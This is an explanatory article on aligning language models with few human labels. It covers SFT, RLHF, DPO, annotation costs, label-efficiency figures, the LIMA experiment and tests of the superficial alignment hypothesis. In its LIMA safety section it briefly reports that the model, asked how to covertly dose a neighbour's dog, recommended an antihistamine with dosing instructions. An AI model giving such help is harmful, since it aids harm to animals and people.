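# Aligning language models with small annotation budgets

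## What an annotation budget buys and how efficiency is measured

A large language model is first trained to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This stage, called pretraining, gives it grammar, facts and some ability to reason, but doesn't train it to answer questions helpfully. Alignment is the further training that makes the model respond as people want. It has usually relied on people to write example answers or judge a model's answers. Large developers have paid for hundreds of thousands of these examples and judgments, while a university group or a volunteer project may be able to pay for a few hundred or a few thousand. A team's annotation budget is the number of examples or judgments it can pay for, or their cost in money or hours.

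Researchers have proposed many ways to stretch a small annotation budget, and they claim savings of twofold to a thousandfold. The meaning of these figures depends on what the annotators produce, how training uses their work, and what the researchers counted.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

A demonstration is a prompt paired with a response that the model learns to imitate. For example, an annotator might receive the request "explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue" and write a good answer. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training the pretrained model on these pairs. It adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the average of −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model assigns to the written response y given the prompt x. The model becomes more likely to produce answers like the written ones, in both content and manner. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement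 Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that good answers are expensive to write and that qualities such as politeness or harmlessness are hard to capture in a single correct response.

A preference comparison is less work for the annotator, who sees two responses to one prompt and says which is better. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public collection of human judgments on the answers of many models. A person asked, "Do you know who the South African president is?" One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person preferred that answer. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Even when both answers are wrong, the label carries information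 if one is less wrong than the other.

The information is noisy, though. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) had two people judge the same 50 pairs of responses for each of two tasks. They agreed on 80% of the pairs for general helpfulness but only 60% for summaries, where coin-flipping would give about 50%.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Because people disagree, the standard model of preferences predicts a probability and not a fixed winner. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that each response has a hidden score, its reward r, and that only the difference between two rewards matters:

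P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose the Ramaphosa answer has a reward of 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that 82% of judgments will favour Ramaphosa. Adding 10 to both rewards would not change this prediction, because it depends only on the difference.

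A reward model estimates these hidden scores. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the final layer with one that outputs a single number, and they train it to minimise −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over the collected comparisons. In the example, a vote for Ramaphosa gives a loss of 0.20. A vote for Zuma would give 1.70 and would push the two scores about four and a half times as hard, because it contradicts the prediction. The model can therefore learn more from some comparisons than from others, and active selection tries to exploit this by using a model's predictions to choose what people label next.

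Once trained, a reward model can score any number of new responses without further human work, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on this. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The algorithm maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, τ · KL(π‖π₀), where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far the model π has moved from a reference model π₀, normally the SFT model. Without the penalty, the model tends to drift towards responses that the reward model scores too highly.

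Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. The best possible solution of the RLHF objective has a known form: it gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/τ). Solving for the reward, and writing β for τ as is usual in DPO, gives r = β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula yields a loss that contains only the language model itself:

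DPO loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B)) ] )

Here A is the preferred response and B the rejected one. At the start of training, π equals π₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has multiplied the probability of the Ramaphosa answer by e² (about 7) and divided that of the Zuma answer by e³ (about 20). The bracket is now 5, the implied probability of the human choice is σ(0.5) = 0.62, and the loss has fallen to 0.47.

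### What a label costs

The cost of a comparison depends mostly on how long it takes, what the annotator earns and how many people judge the same pair. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models, reports that each pair takes 10 seconds to 5 minutes and costs $0.10 to $0.70. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), annotators earned £9 an hour, about $12, for the simpler work of marking TikTok comments for hate speech, and each label cost 8.3 cents. At that wage, one person's comparison would cost about 3 cents to $1 over the Skywork range of times.

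Other estimates are higher. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) cites $0.67 per comparison, the price another team paid a commercial annotation service. Banerjee and colleagues use $1.30, at which $1,000 buys 769 comparisons. They took the total a 2022 project paid its crowdworkers, at least $60,000, and divided it by the number of samples collected, so the figure covers only labour and comes from somewhat different work. A machine-labelled pair cost them one or two cents.

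Public prices for demonstrations are older and rougher, and the leading developers seldom publish what they pay. Raghavendra and colleagues use a 2021 estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 per example, which can hardly cover a long answer by a specialist. Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model*, written around the time of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, described basic instructions as fairly cheap and a scientific report as extremely costly. It put large developers' spending on fine-tuning data at $10 million or more.

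The minimum cost is much higher with a specialist vendor. Lambert reports that even a smaller contract costs about $500,000 and delivers data in weekly batches over six weeks. Buyers can expect to discard a larger share of the early batches. Vendors also prioritize large customers. Many new teams skip human data and use AI feedback (labels from a language model) or a reward model trained by someone else.

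A team that pays annotators must decide what to ask them for. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the budget constraint for a related problem, in which a content moderator can either quickly compare two machine assessments and pick the better one or carry out a full investigation. If a comparison costs 1 unit and an investigation costs ρ units, a budget B allows any mix with ρ · (investigations) + (comparisons) ≤ B. With B = 1,000 and ρ = 4, 100 investigations leave room for 600 comparisons.

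For language models, the mix of demonstrations and comparisons can matter as much as the total number of examples. Raghavendra and colleagues ran more than 1,000 training runs on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, with budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples. Below 1,000 examples, spending the whole budget on demonstrations worked best. As the budget grew beyond that, the best share of comparisons rose. On summaries, helpfulness and school mathematics, 5,000 examples with a quarter demonstrations did as well as 20,000 with three quarters demonstrations. Using no demonstrations at all hurt results, most of all in mathematics, where the model had to learn to set out its steps before comparisons could improve them. These results assume that a demonstration and a comparison cost the same. When the researchers varied the relative price, demonstrations kept their advantage only at small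 budgets or when they were much cheaper than comparisons.

### How many labels people collect

According to Lambert, NVIDIA's HelpSteer series contains the largest recent sets of human comparisons released for training models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 40,476 pairs, more than four times as many as the previous release, and over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Dataset sizes usually count pairs, and the number of human judgments can be several times larger. Wang and colleagues had three to five people judge each pair and kept the three answers that agreed most, so they collected at least 121,000 judgments. The MultiPref dataset has four annotations per pair, two from experts and two from crowdworkers. *ResponseRank* (2025) trains on one of the four, chosen at random, to imitate ordinary data collection.

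| Dataset | Released | Pairs | Who judged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR summaries | 2020 | 93,000 | paid annotators | Banerjee and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness part | 2022 | 115,396 | crowdworkers | *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors* |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 2024 | 9,125 | 3–5 people per pair | Wang and colleagues |
| MultiPref | 2024 | 10,461 | 2 experts and 2 crowdworkers per pair | *ResponseRank* |
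| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | 40,476 | 3–5 people per pair, specialists for some subjects | Wang and colleagues |

The size of a preference dataset alone is a poor guide to its usefulness. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset has 385,000 pairs, collected without paying annotators by treating the higher-scored of two Reddit comments as the preferred one. Banerjee and colleagues trained three models on samples of it, and all three became less helpful.

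### Who works with small budgets

Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, so academic groups and open projects cannot simply repeat what a large developer did.

Speakers of less-resourced languages have a harder problem because little existing data is useful to them. The multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference has 8,063 pairs in 13 languages. Chinese accounts for 30%, Polish and Indonesian account for a little over 2% each (fewer than 180 pairs), and no African language is included. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset in which 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English, including Hindi and Portuguese. Its creators knew of only one other open multilingual human preference dataset, which is mostly English and Spanish.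 Paid collection can produce substantial amounts of data. *PLURAL* (2026) extracted 53,988 rows by Indian annotators and 32,648 by Brazilian annotators from Community Alignment, counting only prompts that the annotators had written themselves.

In expert fields, qualified annotators are scarce. Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for science questions and work experience in software engineering for code. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) considers asking a model's users instead, since they know their own questions best and cost nothing. But nobody checks whether a user reads both answers before clicking. Cai and Li represent each user's attentiveness as a number η between 0 and 1. If 70% of careful judges would prefer answer A, a user with η = 0.5 picks A only 60% of the time, and a user with η = 0 chooses at random. These free labels suit a company with a large user base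 more than a small team.

### Label efficiency

A learning curve plots a model's performance against the number of labels that went into its training. The usual measure of performance is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge, human or machine, prefers the model's response to another model's or to a reference answer. To compare two methods, one fixes a target on the vertical axis and reads off how many labels each needs to reach it:

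label efficiency = (labels the baseline needs) / (labels the new method needs)

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report an efficiency of more than 10 in this sense. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched what conventional RLHF achieved with 200,000. They describe both learning curves with the formula w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b), where w(n) is the win rate after n labels, a is the number of labels at which the win rate is 50%, and b sets how fast the curve climbs after that.

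Two hypothetical methods show how the ratio behaves under the formula. Both have a = 100, with b = 0.1 for the baseline and b = 0.2 for the new method.

| Target win rate | Labels, baseline | Labels, new method | Label efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 930 | 305 | 3 |
| 65% | 3,540 | 595 | 6 |
| 70% | 16,500 | 1,290 | 13 |
| 75% | 102,400 | 3,200 | 32 |

One could truthfully describe this method as 3 times or 32 times as efficient as the baseline. The larger figure corresponds to a modest difference in quality: with 3,200 labels each, the new method wins 75% of the time and the baseline 65%. The ratio is so high because the baseline's curve is nearly flat at this level, so small measurement errors produce large errors in the ratio. Lowering only the baseline's target from 75% to 74% would reduce the labels it needs to 69,000 and the efficiency ratio from 32 to 22. That one-point change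 is smaller than the standard error of a test that records one win or loss on each of 1,000 prompts, which is about 1.4 points at this level.

Asghari and colleagues project that their method with 1 million labels would match conventional RLHF with 1 billion, a thousandfold gain. They had 200,000 training prompts, so the projection assumes that the fitted curves keep their shape far beyond the data. In the invented example, the efficiency always equals the new method's labels divided by 100, so it would reach 1,000 at 100,000 labels without any new experiments. The tenfold gain has much better support than the thousandfold one, although a reward model replaced the human judges in both cases. The tenfold gain also depends on the baseline, which gathers every response from the original model before training starts. The team's own simpler methods, which update the model while labels come in,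 already do much better than this baseline.

Label efficiency also depends on how performance is measured. Suppose the two invented methods also take a test of factual accuracy. The new method reaches 60% with 2,000 labels and the baseline with 3,000, an efficiency of 1.5. If the new method then levels off at 66%, it has no label efficiency at a target of 70%, which it never reaches. Banerjee and colleagues found the same problem in real data when they tested human-labelled pairs against machine-labelled ones. On helpfulness, 10,000 human-labelled pairs, costing an estimated $13,000, gave better results than the best from machine labels for two of three models. On summaries, human labels did not match machine labels at any budget tested. For the two models where human labels did better on helpfulness, they were more efficient per pair, but machine labels were more than ten times as efficient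 per dollar.

Real curves can also fall before they rise. Banerjee and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model, on human comparisons of summaries. Its win rate was 41% before training, 20% after 230 pairs and 31% after 3,000. It took about 6,000 pairs, or $7,800, to return to 41%. They suggest that a small dataset damaged a skill the model already had. On a curve like this, a team with money for only a few hundred comparisons would stop before the recovery.

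### Labels, training data and computation

"Efficient" can refer to fewer human labels, less training data or less computation, and a method may reduce one while increasing another. Training on a small selection from an existing dataset reduces data and computing time, but someone still had to pay for all the labels. LIMA, a 2023 experiment that fine-tuned a model on a thousand curated examples, used far less training data but relied on careful human selection and writing. *Skywork-Reward-V2*, by contrast, used a very large training set, of which people verified only a couple of percent, fewer than 500,000 pairs, while an automatic process added tens of millions more.

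Methods that choose their comparisons carefully tend to need more computation. For every prompt, Asghari and colleagues generate 16 responses, score them with an ensemble of 100 small networks, and submit for labelling the pair on which the networks' predictions differ most. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, match earlier datasets with as little as one sixth of the labelled data, but they generate answers to each prompt with 30 language models and use only two of them. A language model then labels the pair, so they have shown a saving in labels but not yet in human work.

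For small models this is often a good trade. Raghavendra and colleagues rented a graphics processor for $1.75 an hour and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples in about an hour, or less than two hundredths of a cent per example. A human-written example at $0.50 to $1.00 costs roughly 3,000 to 6,000 times as much. But this comparison covers a single training run, and teams usually need more than one. Banerjee and colleagues used about 9,650 processor-hours across all their experiments. At $1.75 an hour, that would cost nearly $17,000, more than the largest human annotation budget they tested.

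## The LIMA experiment: a thousand curated examples

In May 2023, a group led by researchers at Meta AI fine-tuned a large pretrained model on exactly 1,000 demonstrations, without preference comparisons or a reward model. Other projects at the time used tens of thousands of examples or more, and the leading developers added RLHF. *LIMA*, short for "Less Is More for Alignment" (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), reported that people judged the model's answers equal to or better than those of GPT-4, then the strongest model available, in 43% of cases. The group presented the result as evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that alignment mainly teaches style and format.

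### Where the examples came from

Three quarters of the examples came from public websites, where volunteers had already done much of the sorting by voting and editing. Lengths in the table are in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

| Source | Examples | Average prompt | Average response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 117 | 523 |
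| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 119 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 12 | 1,811 |
| Reddit, r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 34 | 274 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 236 | 92 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 40 | 334 |

Stack Exchange is a network of 179 question-and-answer communities. Zhou and colleagues dropped five niche ones and drew equal numbers of examples from two groups, 75 technical communities and 99 others. They sampled with a "temperature" of 3, which stops the biggest communities from dominating. On the usual definition, a community's share is then proportional to the cube root of its size, so one with 1,000 times as many questions as another supplies only ten times as many examples. Within each community they took the highest-scored questions that made sense from the title alone, and the top answer to each if its score was at least 10. An automatic filter then removed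 answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, were written in the first person, or mentioned other answers. Most of these rules select posts that already read like an assistant's reply, and have little to do with accuracy.

For wikiHow, a site of how-to articles, the researchers picked a category at random and then an article within it. They used the title as the prompt and the article as the response. These articles are so long that 200 of them make up about half of the roughly 750,000 tokens in the training set. Reddit users often vote for jokes over useful answers, so the researchers chose 150 stories and poems from the site by hand.

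The authors wrote another 200 examples themselves. Two groups of authors, A and B, each made up 250 prompts from their own interests and those of friends. Of group A's prompts, 200 went into training and 50 became a development set for checking progress. The authors wrote the 200 training answers in a uniform tone, and many acknowledge the question before answering it. Early trials had shown that this consistency helped. The training set also includes 13 toxic or malicious prompts, with answers that refuse in part or in full and explain why. The last 50 examples came from Super-Natural Instructions, an existing collection of language tasks. Each was lightly edited and came from a different task, such as summarizing or paraphrasing.

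### Training and the choice of a stopping point

Zhou and colleagues trained LLaMA 65B, Meta's pretrained model with 65 billion parameters, using ordinary SFT for 15 epochs, or passes through the data. Each update used 32 examples, so the run took only about 470 updates.

Deciding when to stop training was harder because two automatic measures conflicted. Researchers often watch perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not trained on. Perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples rose as training went on, which usually means a model is memorizing its training set. But ChatGPT's grades for the model's responses rose too. The team therefore picked a version from between the fifth and tenth epochs by hand, using the 50 development prompts. This added to the human work of preparing the 1,000 examples. Reading one response to each prompt from six saved versions,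 for instance, would mean reading 300 responses.

### The comparison with five other models

The test set had 300 prompts, 230 from group B and 70 from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit. Crowdworkers compared LIMA's response to a prompt with another model's, and chose the better one or marked neither as significantly better. Four of the five other models were the April 2023 versions of OpenAI's DaVinci003 and GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. The team made the fifth, Alpaca 65B, by fine-tuning the same LLaMA model used for LIMA on the 52,000 machine-generated examples of the Alpaca dataset.

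The headline figure of 43% combines wins and ties. *MetaAI*, a critical post on the discussion forum LessWrong, lists wins and losses separately and estimates how the votes would have split if ties had not been allowed.

| Other model | LIMA better | Neither | Other better | LIMA equal or better | LIMA's share without ties (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 74% | 64% |
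| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 65% | 54% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 58% | 45% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 46% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 43% | 29% |

LIMA won 18% of cases against GPT-4 and won or tied 43%. If annotators had been required to choose a winner, LIMA would have won an estimated 29%. This estimate assumes that an annotator's preference varies across cases along a bell curve, and that the annotator reports a tie whenever the preference is too weak to matter. On a standard bell curve, 18% of cases fall below −0.92 and 43% fall below −0.18. The midpoint of these two values is −0.55, and 29% of cases fall below it. Discarding the ties instead gives LIMA 24%.

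"Equal or better" counts ties in favor of whichever model is named first. By the same convention, GPT-4's answer was equal to or better than LIMA's in 82% of cases, and Bard's in 67%. Zhou and colleagues stated the convention openly, but some press coverage omitted it. The Decoder's *Meta's new LIMA language model reaches GPT-4 level* reported that evaluators "preferred" LIMA to GPT-4 43% of the time, when the true share was 18%. Analytics India Magazine quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, as putting LIMA on par with GPT-4 and Bard.

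The results against DaVinci003 and Bard, in the middle of the table, are also less certain than they look. If each prompt received one judgment, LIMA beat DaVinci003 on about 132 prompts and lost on 105, and it beat Bard on 99 and lost on 126. Both gaps are a little under two standard errors, so chance could plausibly explain either. The win over Alpaca and the losses to Claude and GPT-4 are far too large for chance to be a plausible explanation.

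Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-4 as the judge and found much the same pattern. GPT-4 chose LIMA's answer over its own 19% of the time. On a shared set of 50 comparisons, crowdworkers agreed with each other 82% of the time and with GPT-4 78% of the time. These figures count half a point when only one of the two judges marked a tie.

A later test with more prompts gives a similar ranking. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compares many models on AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 judges each model's answers to 805 prompts against those of DaVinci003. LIMA's win rate was 62.7%, Claude's 88.4% and GPT-4's 95.3%.

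### Grades, conversations and sensitive prompts

Comparing LIMA with a commercial product may not show whether its answers are good enough to use, so Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 of its responses themselves. They rated 50% excellent and 38% adequate, and failed 12%. For 43 of the 50 prompts, the training set contained an example in a related format, such as a letter or a request for advice. To test unfamiliar requests, the team added 13 new prompts to the other seven. Of these 20 responses, nine were excellent, seven were adequate and four failed. The failure rate was higher, at 20%, but with so few prompts the true rate could be from about 8% to 42%.

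None of the 1,000 examples was a conversation. In ten live chats, LIMA could refer back to earlier turns, but it failed on 15 of 42 turns, and six of the chats went wrong within three exchanges. When one user asked for a fictional essay based on its previous answer, LIMA largely repeated that answer. The team then collected 30 dialogues, writing ten and adapting 20 from Stack Exchange comment threads, and fine-tuned the original LLaMA model again on all 1,030 examples. The new model failed on one of 46 turns, and the share of excellent turns rose from 45% to 76%. GAIR's public release, *Dataset for LIMA*, contains all 1,030 examples.

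Adding formatting examples had a similar effect on a smaller scale. LIMA had trouble with requests for a particular structure, such as a bulleted summary. After the team added six examples with formatting constraints, the model could write a marketing plan under headings the user specified, although no training example contained a marketing plan. This is strong evidence that a few examples can bring out a form of response the model could almost produce already. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the researchers ran only ten chats and graded the turns themselves.

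Safety results were weaker. LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts (80%): 18 of the 20 without malicious intent, but only six of the ten with it. It tended to fail when the malicious intent was implicit. In one prompt, a user complained about a neighbour's barking dog and asked what to slip into its food that would "look natural". LIMA recommended an antihistamine and gave dosing instructions.

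*MetaAI* objects that the team did not put the same 30 prompts to Claude, Bard or GPT-4, which would have taken a few hours at most. Without those results, nobody can tell whether 80% was poor or typical for the time. The post also cites a computer security adage that anyone can design a system they cannot break themselves. The researchers did break theirs, six times in 30 attempts, with prompts they had mostly written themselves, and determined outsiders would probably have broken it more often.

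One commenter on the post distinguished how often a model responds well from how confident one can be that no input will produce a dangerous response. LIMA's tests measured only how often the model responded well, using one response per prompt. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer.

### Diversity, quality and quantity

The team tested which property of the data mattered by running ablations, experiments that change one factor and hold the rest constant. They used a much smaller LLaMA model, with 7 billion parameters, and usually trained it on 2,000 examples because 1,000 gave less stable results. Each model generated five responses to every test prompt, and ChatGPT graded their helpfulness from 1 to 6.

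To test the effect of diversity, LIMA compared a model trained on filtered Stack Exchange answers with one trained on wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all "how to" questions. The Stack Exchange model scored significantly higher. But the two sources differ in much more than prompt diversity, as the researchers acknowledged. In the main dataset, the average wikiHow response is more than three times as long as the average Stack Exchange one. A model trained only on wikiHow may do badly because it answers short questions with long articles. A cleaner test would have compared 2,000 Stack Exchange answers from a handful of communities with 2,000 from all of them.

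The quality test did use a single source, Stack Exchange. A model trained on filtered answers scored half a point higher on the six-point scale than one trained on unfiltered answers. The filter selects for votes, length and an impersonal tone at once, so the gain could come from better content or from answers that sound more like an assistant.

A half-point gain in ChatGPT's grades is weak evidence of better content. Its grading instructions reserve the top grade for responses that use headings, bullet points or numbered lists, and no grade depends on whether the facts are right. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, later found that language models acting as judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety, and that their preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge or instruction following.

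In the test most closely tied to the phrase "less is more", Zhou and colleagues trained on increasingly large samples of filtered Stack Exchange answers, up to a 16-fold increase, and the grades stayed flat. They concluded that adding examples may not help unless the prompts also become more varied. The result does not show that more data is useless in general, because every added example came from the same source and passed through the same filter. If the team kept taking the highest-scored questions first, the larger samples also included lower-scored questions from each community, so quality may have fallen as quantity rose.

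Li and colleagues, five of whose eight authors had also worked on LIMA, soon found a different pattern with other data. They had a model write instructions to match passages of web text, rate the resulting pairs, and keep the best. Adding unrated pairs did not improve a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Adding highly rated ones kept improving it, and the curve had not levelled off at about 40,000. They summarized each dataset by fitting

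w = α log N + C

where w is the win rate against DaVinci003, N is the number of examples, C is a constant and α measures how fast the win rate climbs. LIMA's own data had an α of 2.86, so more of it still helped within the range they tested. Human-written examples from Open Assistant, a volunteer project, had 4.43, and the best-rated web pairs 6.95. The plateau in the LIMA study therefore looks like a property of that data and that grader, and a poor basis for a general rule that returns stop at a thousand or two.

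### Missing benchmarks and shared habits

The LessWrong post complained most insistently that LIMA had not been tested on standard benchmarks, the public tests researchers usually use to compare models. Its author wanted to see scores for general knowledge, common sense and the repetition of popular falsehoods. Several commenters disagreed. One pointed out that tests such as MMLU, a large set of exam questions, measure abilities that alignment training seldom improves, so an unchanged score would have shown little about alignment. Another called the critique "a bit overstated" because benchmark questions leak into training data, many are badly made, and human evaluation is generally the better guide. The same commenter thought it was impressive that LIMA could compete with GPT-4 at all, given how strong GPT-4 was.

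The defence works well for general knowledge tests, but it does not settle whether the model's answers are factually accurate. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) trained models to imitate ChatGPT and found that crowdworkers who lacked expertise or time often chose confident answers that were wrong. LIMA's training set taught a fluent, uniform style that could have the same effect, and the study did not check facts separately. In one of its sample conversations, LIMA describes the Apollo 11 landing in vivid detail but has Buzz Aldrin step onto the Moon before Neil Armstrong. *LIMIT* (Jha, Havens and colleagues, 2023) later examined how models trained on such small datasets perform on traditional benchmarks.

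Another problem is that more than three quarters of the test prompts came from group B, colleagues of the people who wrote the training prompts. The two groups were supposed to work separately, but according to a footnote, they had "significant contact" beforehand and shared assumptions are visible in the data. LIMA had therefore been trained on the kinds of questions that this circle of researchers likes to ask, an advantage that none of its rivals had. The 70 Reddit prompts were more independent, but the published comparison combines the results for all 300 prompts. A small team can avoid this problem by taking test prompts from its intended users and not showing those prompts to whoever writes the training examples.

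### The price of a thousand examples

For someone planning a budget, the omission of labour costs may matter most. At the $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration that Raghavendra and colleagues assumed, 1,000 examples would cost at most $1,000. LIMA's examples cost far more than that in expert time, though nobody recorded how much. The 200 answers the researchers wrote themselves average 334 tokens, or roughly 250 words. If each took 20 to 30 minutes, these answers alone would have needed 67 to 100 hours from people who understood language models well. The team also had to write about 500 prompts, select the Reddit stories, design the filters and compare checkpoints. Zhou and colleagues listed the mental effort as the main limitation of their approach and doubted that it would scale.

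The 750 examples from public websites looked free because millions of volunteers had written, voted on and corrected the material over many years. A team can still use that work for everyday questions in English. In a language or specialist field without a large, well-moderated forum, it would have to pay someone to do the same work.

### What the experiment established

Zhou and colleagues took their results as strong support for the view that pretraining matters far more than large-scale fine-tuning or RLHF. *MetaAI* draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same table, that fine-tuning works much worse than RLHF. The table supports neither conclusion, because Claude, Bard, GPT-4 and DaVinci003 were built on different pretrained models. LIMA may have lost to GPT-4 because it lacked RLHF, because LLaMA was a weaker starting point, or for both reasons. Separating these explanations would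 have required a version of LLaMA 65B trained with RLHF, which the study did not include.

Of the models compared with LIMA, only Alpaca 65B shared its base model. People clearly preferred LIMA's answers, which shows that 1,000 carefully chosen human examples worked better than 52,000 machine-generated ones for a strong pretrained model answering mostly single questions in English. This result is useful for a team with little money, and it holds despite the objections to the headline figures. But the two datasets differ in origin and quality as well as size, so the comparison doesn't show that a team should stop at 1,000 if it can afford more examples of the same standard. Li and colleagues list another model built on LLaMA 65B, Guanaco, whose developers used 9,000 examples from Open Assistant. On AlpacaEval, Guanaco won 71.8% of comparisons with DaVinci003, nine percentage points more than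 LIMA.

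## The superficial alignment hypothesis and its tests

The superficial alignment hypothesis combines three claims: a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, alignment teaches style and format but no new abilities, and a small number of examples brings a model to its best performance on a task. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024), which preceded the budget experiments by Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, tested these claims separately.

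Any of these claims can be true while another is false. A model might learn enough mathematics in pretraining to solve school problems but still need thousands of worked examples to solve them reliably. Teaching a model a publisher's house style would change only the format of its answers, but could take many examples if the style has hundreds of rules. And a one-sentence example can be enough to teach a model something it didn't learn in pretraining, such as who won an election held after its training data ended.

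A team with a small budget depends mainly on the claim that few examples are enough. Much of the evidence concerns the other two.

### Comparing base and aligned models token by token

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) examines how alignment changes a model's output by comparing base models, which have had only pretraining, with aligned versions of the same models. The aligned model answers a question, always choosing its most probable next token. For each token in the answer, the researchers give the base model the question and the preceding part of the answer, then check how highly it ranks the aligned model's token.

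Over 1,000 prompts, the base model ranked the aligned model's chosen token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens outside its top three were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However", "Here", "sorry" and "Remember". Words that carried the facts of an answer seldom changed. The differences were largest at the start of a response and shrank as it went on.

This is good evidence that the two models share most of their knowledge, but the test makes them look more alike than they are in use, because the base model always sees the aligned model's answer so far. Once an answer has begun with "Thank you for asking! The", a base model can often finish it well, although on its own it might have repeated the question or made up new questions.

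The count also gives every token equal weight. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bakery bill of $204 + $160 + $330. The aligned model correctly writes $694. The base model's top choice for the first digit of the total is 8 instead of 6, a one-token difference that would make the total wrong.

### Three examples and no training

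If alignment mostly changes style, a prompt might have the same effect. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a method that leaves the base model's parameters unchanged. Every request begins with the same system prompt, a general description of a helpful and honest assistant, followed by the same three examples. The example answers restate the question, give details in a numbered list where that suits the question, and end with a friendly summary. One declines a request for ways to torture a friend who stole money, sympathises and suggests alternatives. The whole prompt is 671 words long.

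The team scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities. GPT-4 graded helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded safety.

| Base model | Without examples | With URIAL | Official aligned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With the two stronger base models, URIAL scored higher than the developers' fine-tuned versions. Three plainly written examples raised Llama-2-7B's score only to 3.18. Retrieving similar examples for each question from a pool of 800,000 raised it to 3.72, still well below URIAL. The style of the examples therefore seems to matter more than their number, although URIAL also benefited from its system prompt. Swapping URIAL's three examples for a different set made little difference, changing the score on Mistral-7B from 4.63 to 4.64.

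URIAL costs almost nothing, so a small team can use it as a baseline before paying for labels. Its scores call for some caution because Lin and colleagues modelled the examples on the list-heavy style of ChatGPT and similar models, and graded the outputs with OpenAI models. They also found that the open models were weak at mathematics and coding, with or without URIAL, and said such tasks may still need fine-tuning.

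Chen and colleagues later ran URIAL on tests with more objective scores and proposed a stricter way to measure how much of alignment is superficial. A language model converts the text so far into a list of numbers, h. Its output layer, a matrix W, multiplies h to give every possible next token a score. Chen and colleagues froze the rest of the base model and added an adjustment ΔW to the output layer, making the scores (W + ΔW)h. They trained ΔW to imitate the aligned model's next-token probabilities. They call whatever this adjustment can copy superficial, because the layers that relate words to one another stay the same.

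| Version of Llama-2-7B | GSM8K accuracy | Harm score (lower is safer) | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 3.84 | 34% |
| Trained on LIMA's examples | 5.8% | 4.63 | 42% |
| URIAL prompt | 4.9% | 1.29 | 41% |
| Retrained output layer | 14.0% | 1.00 | 66% |
| Fully aligned | 23.0% | 1.00 | 68% |

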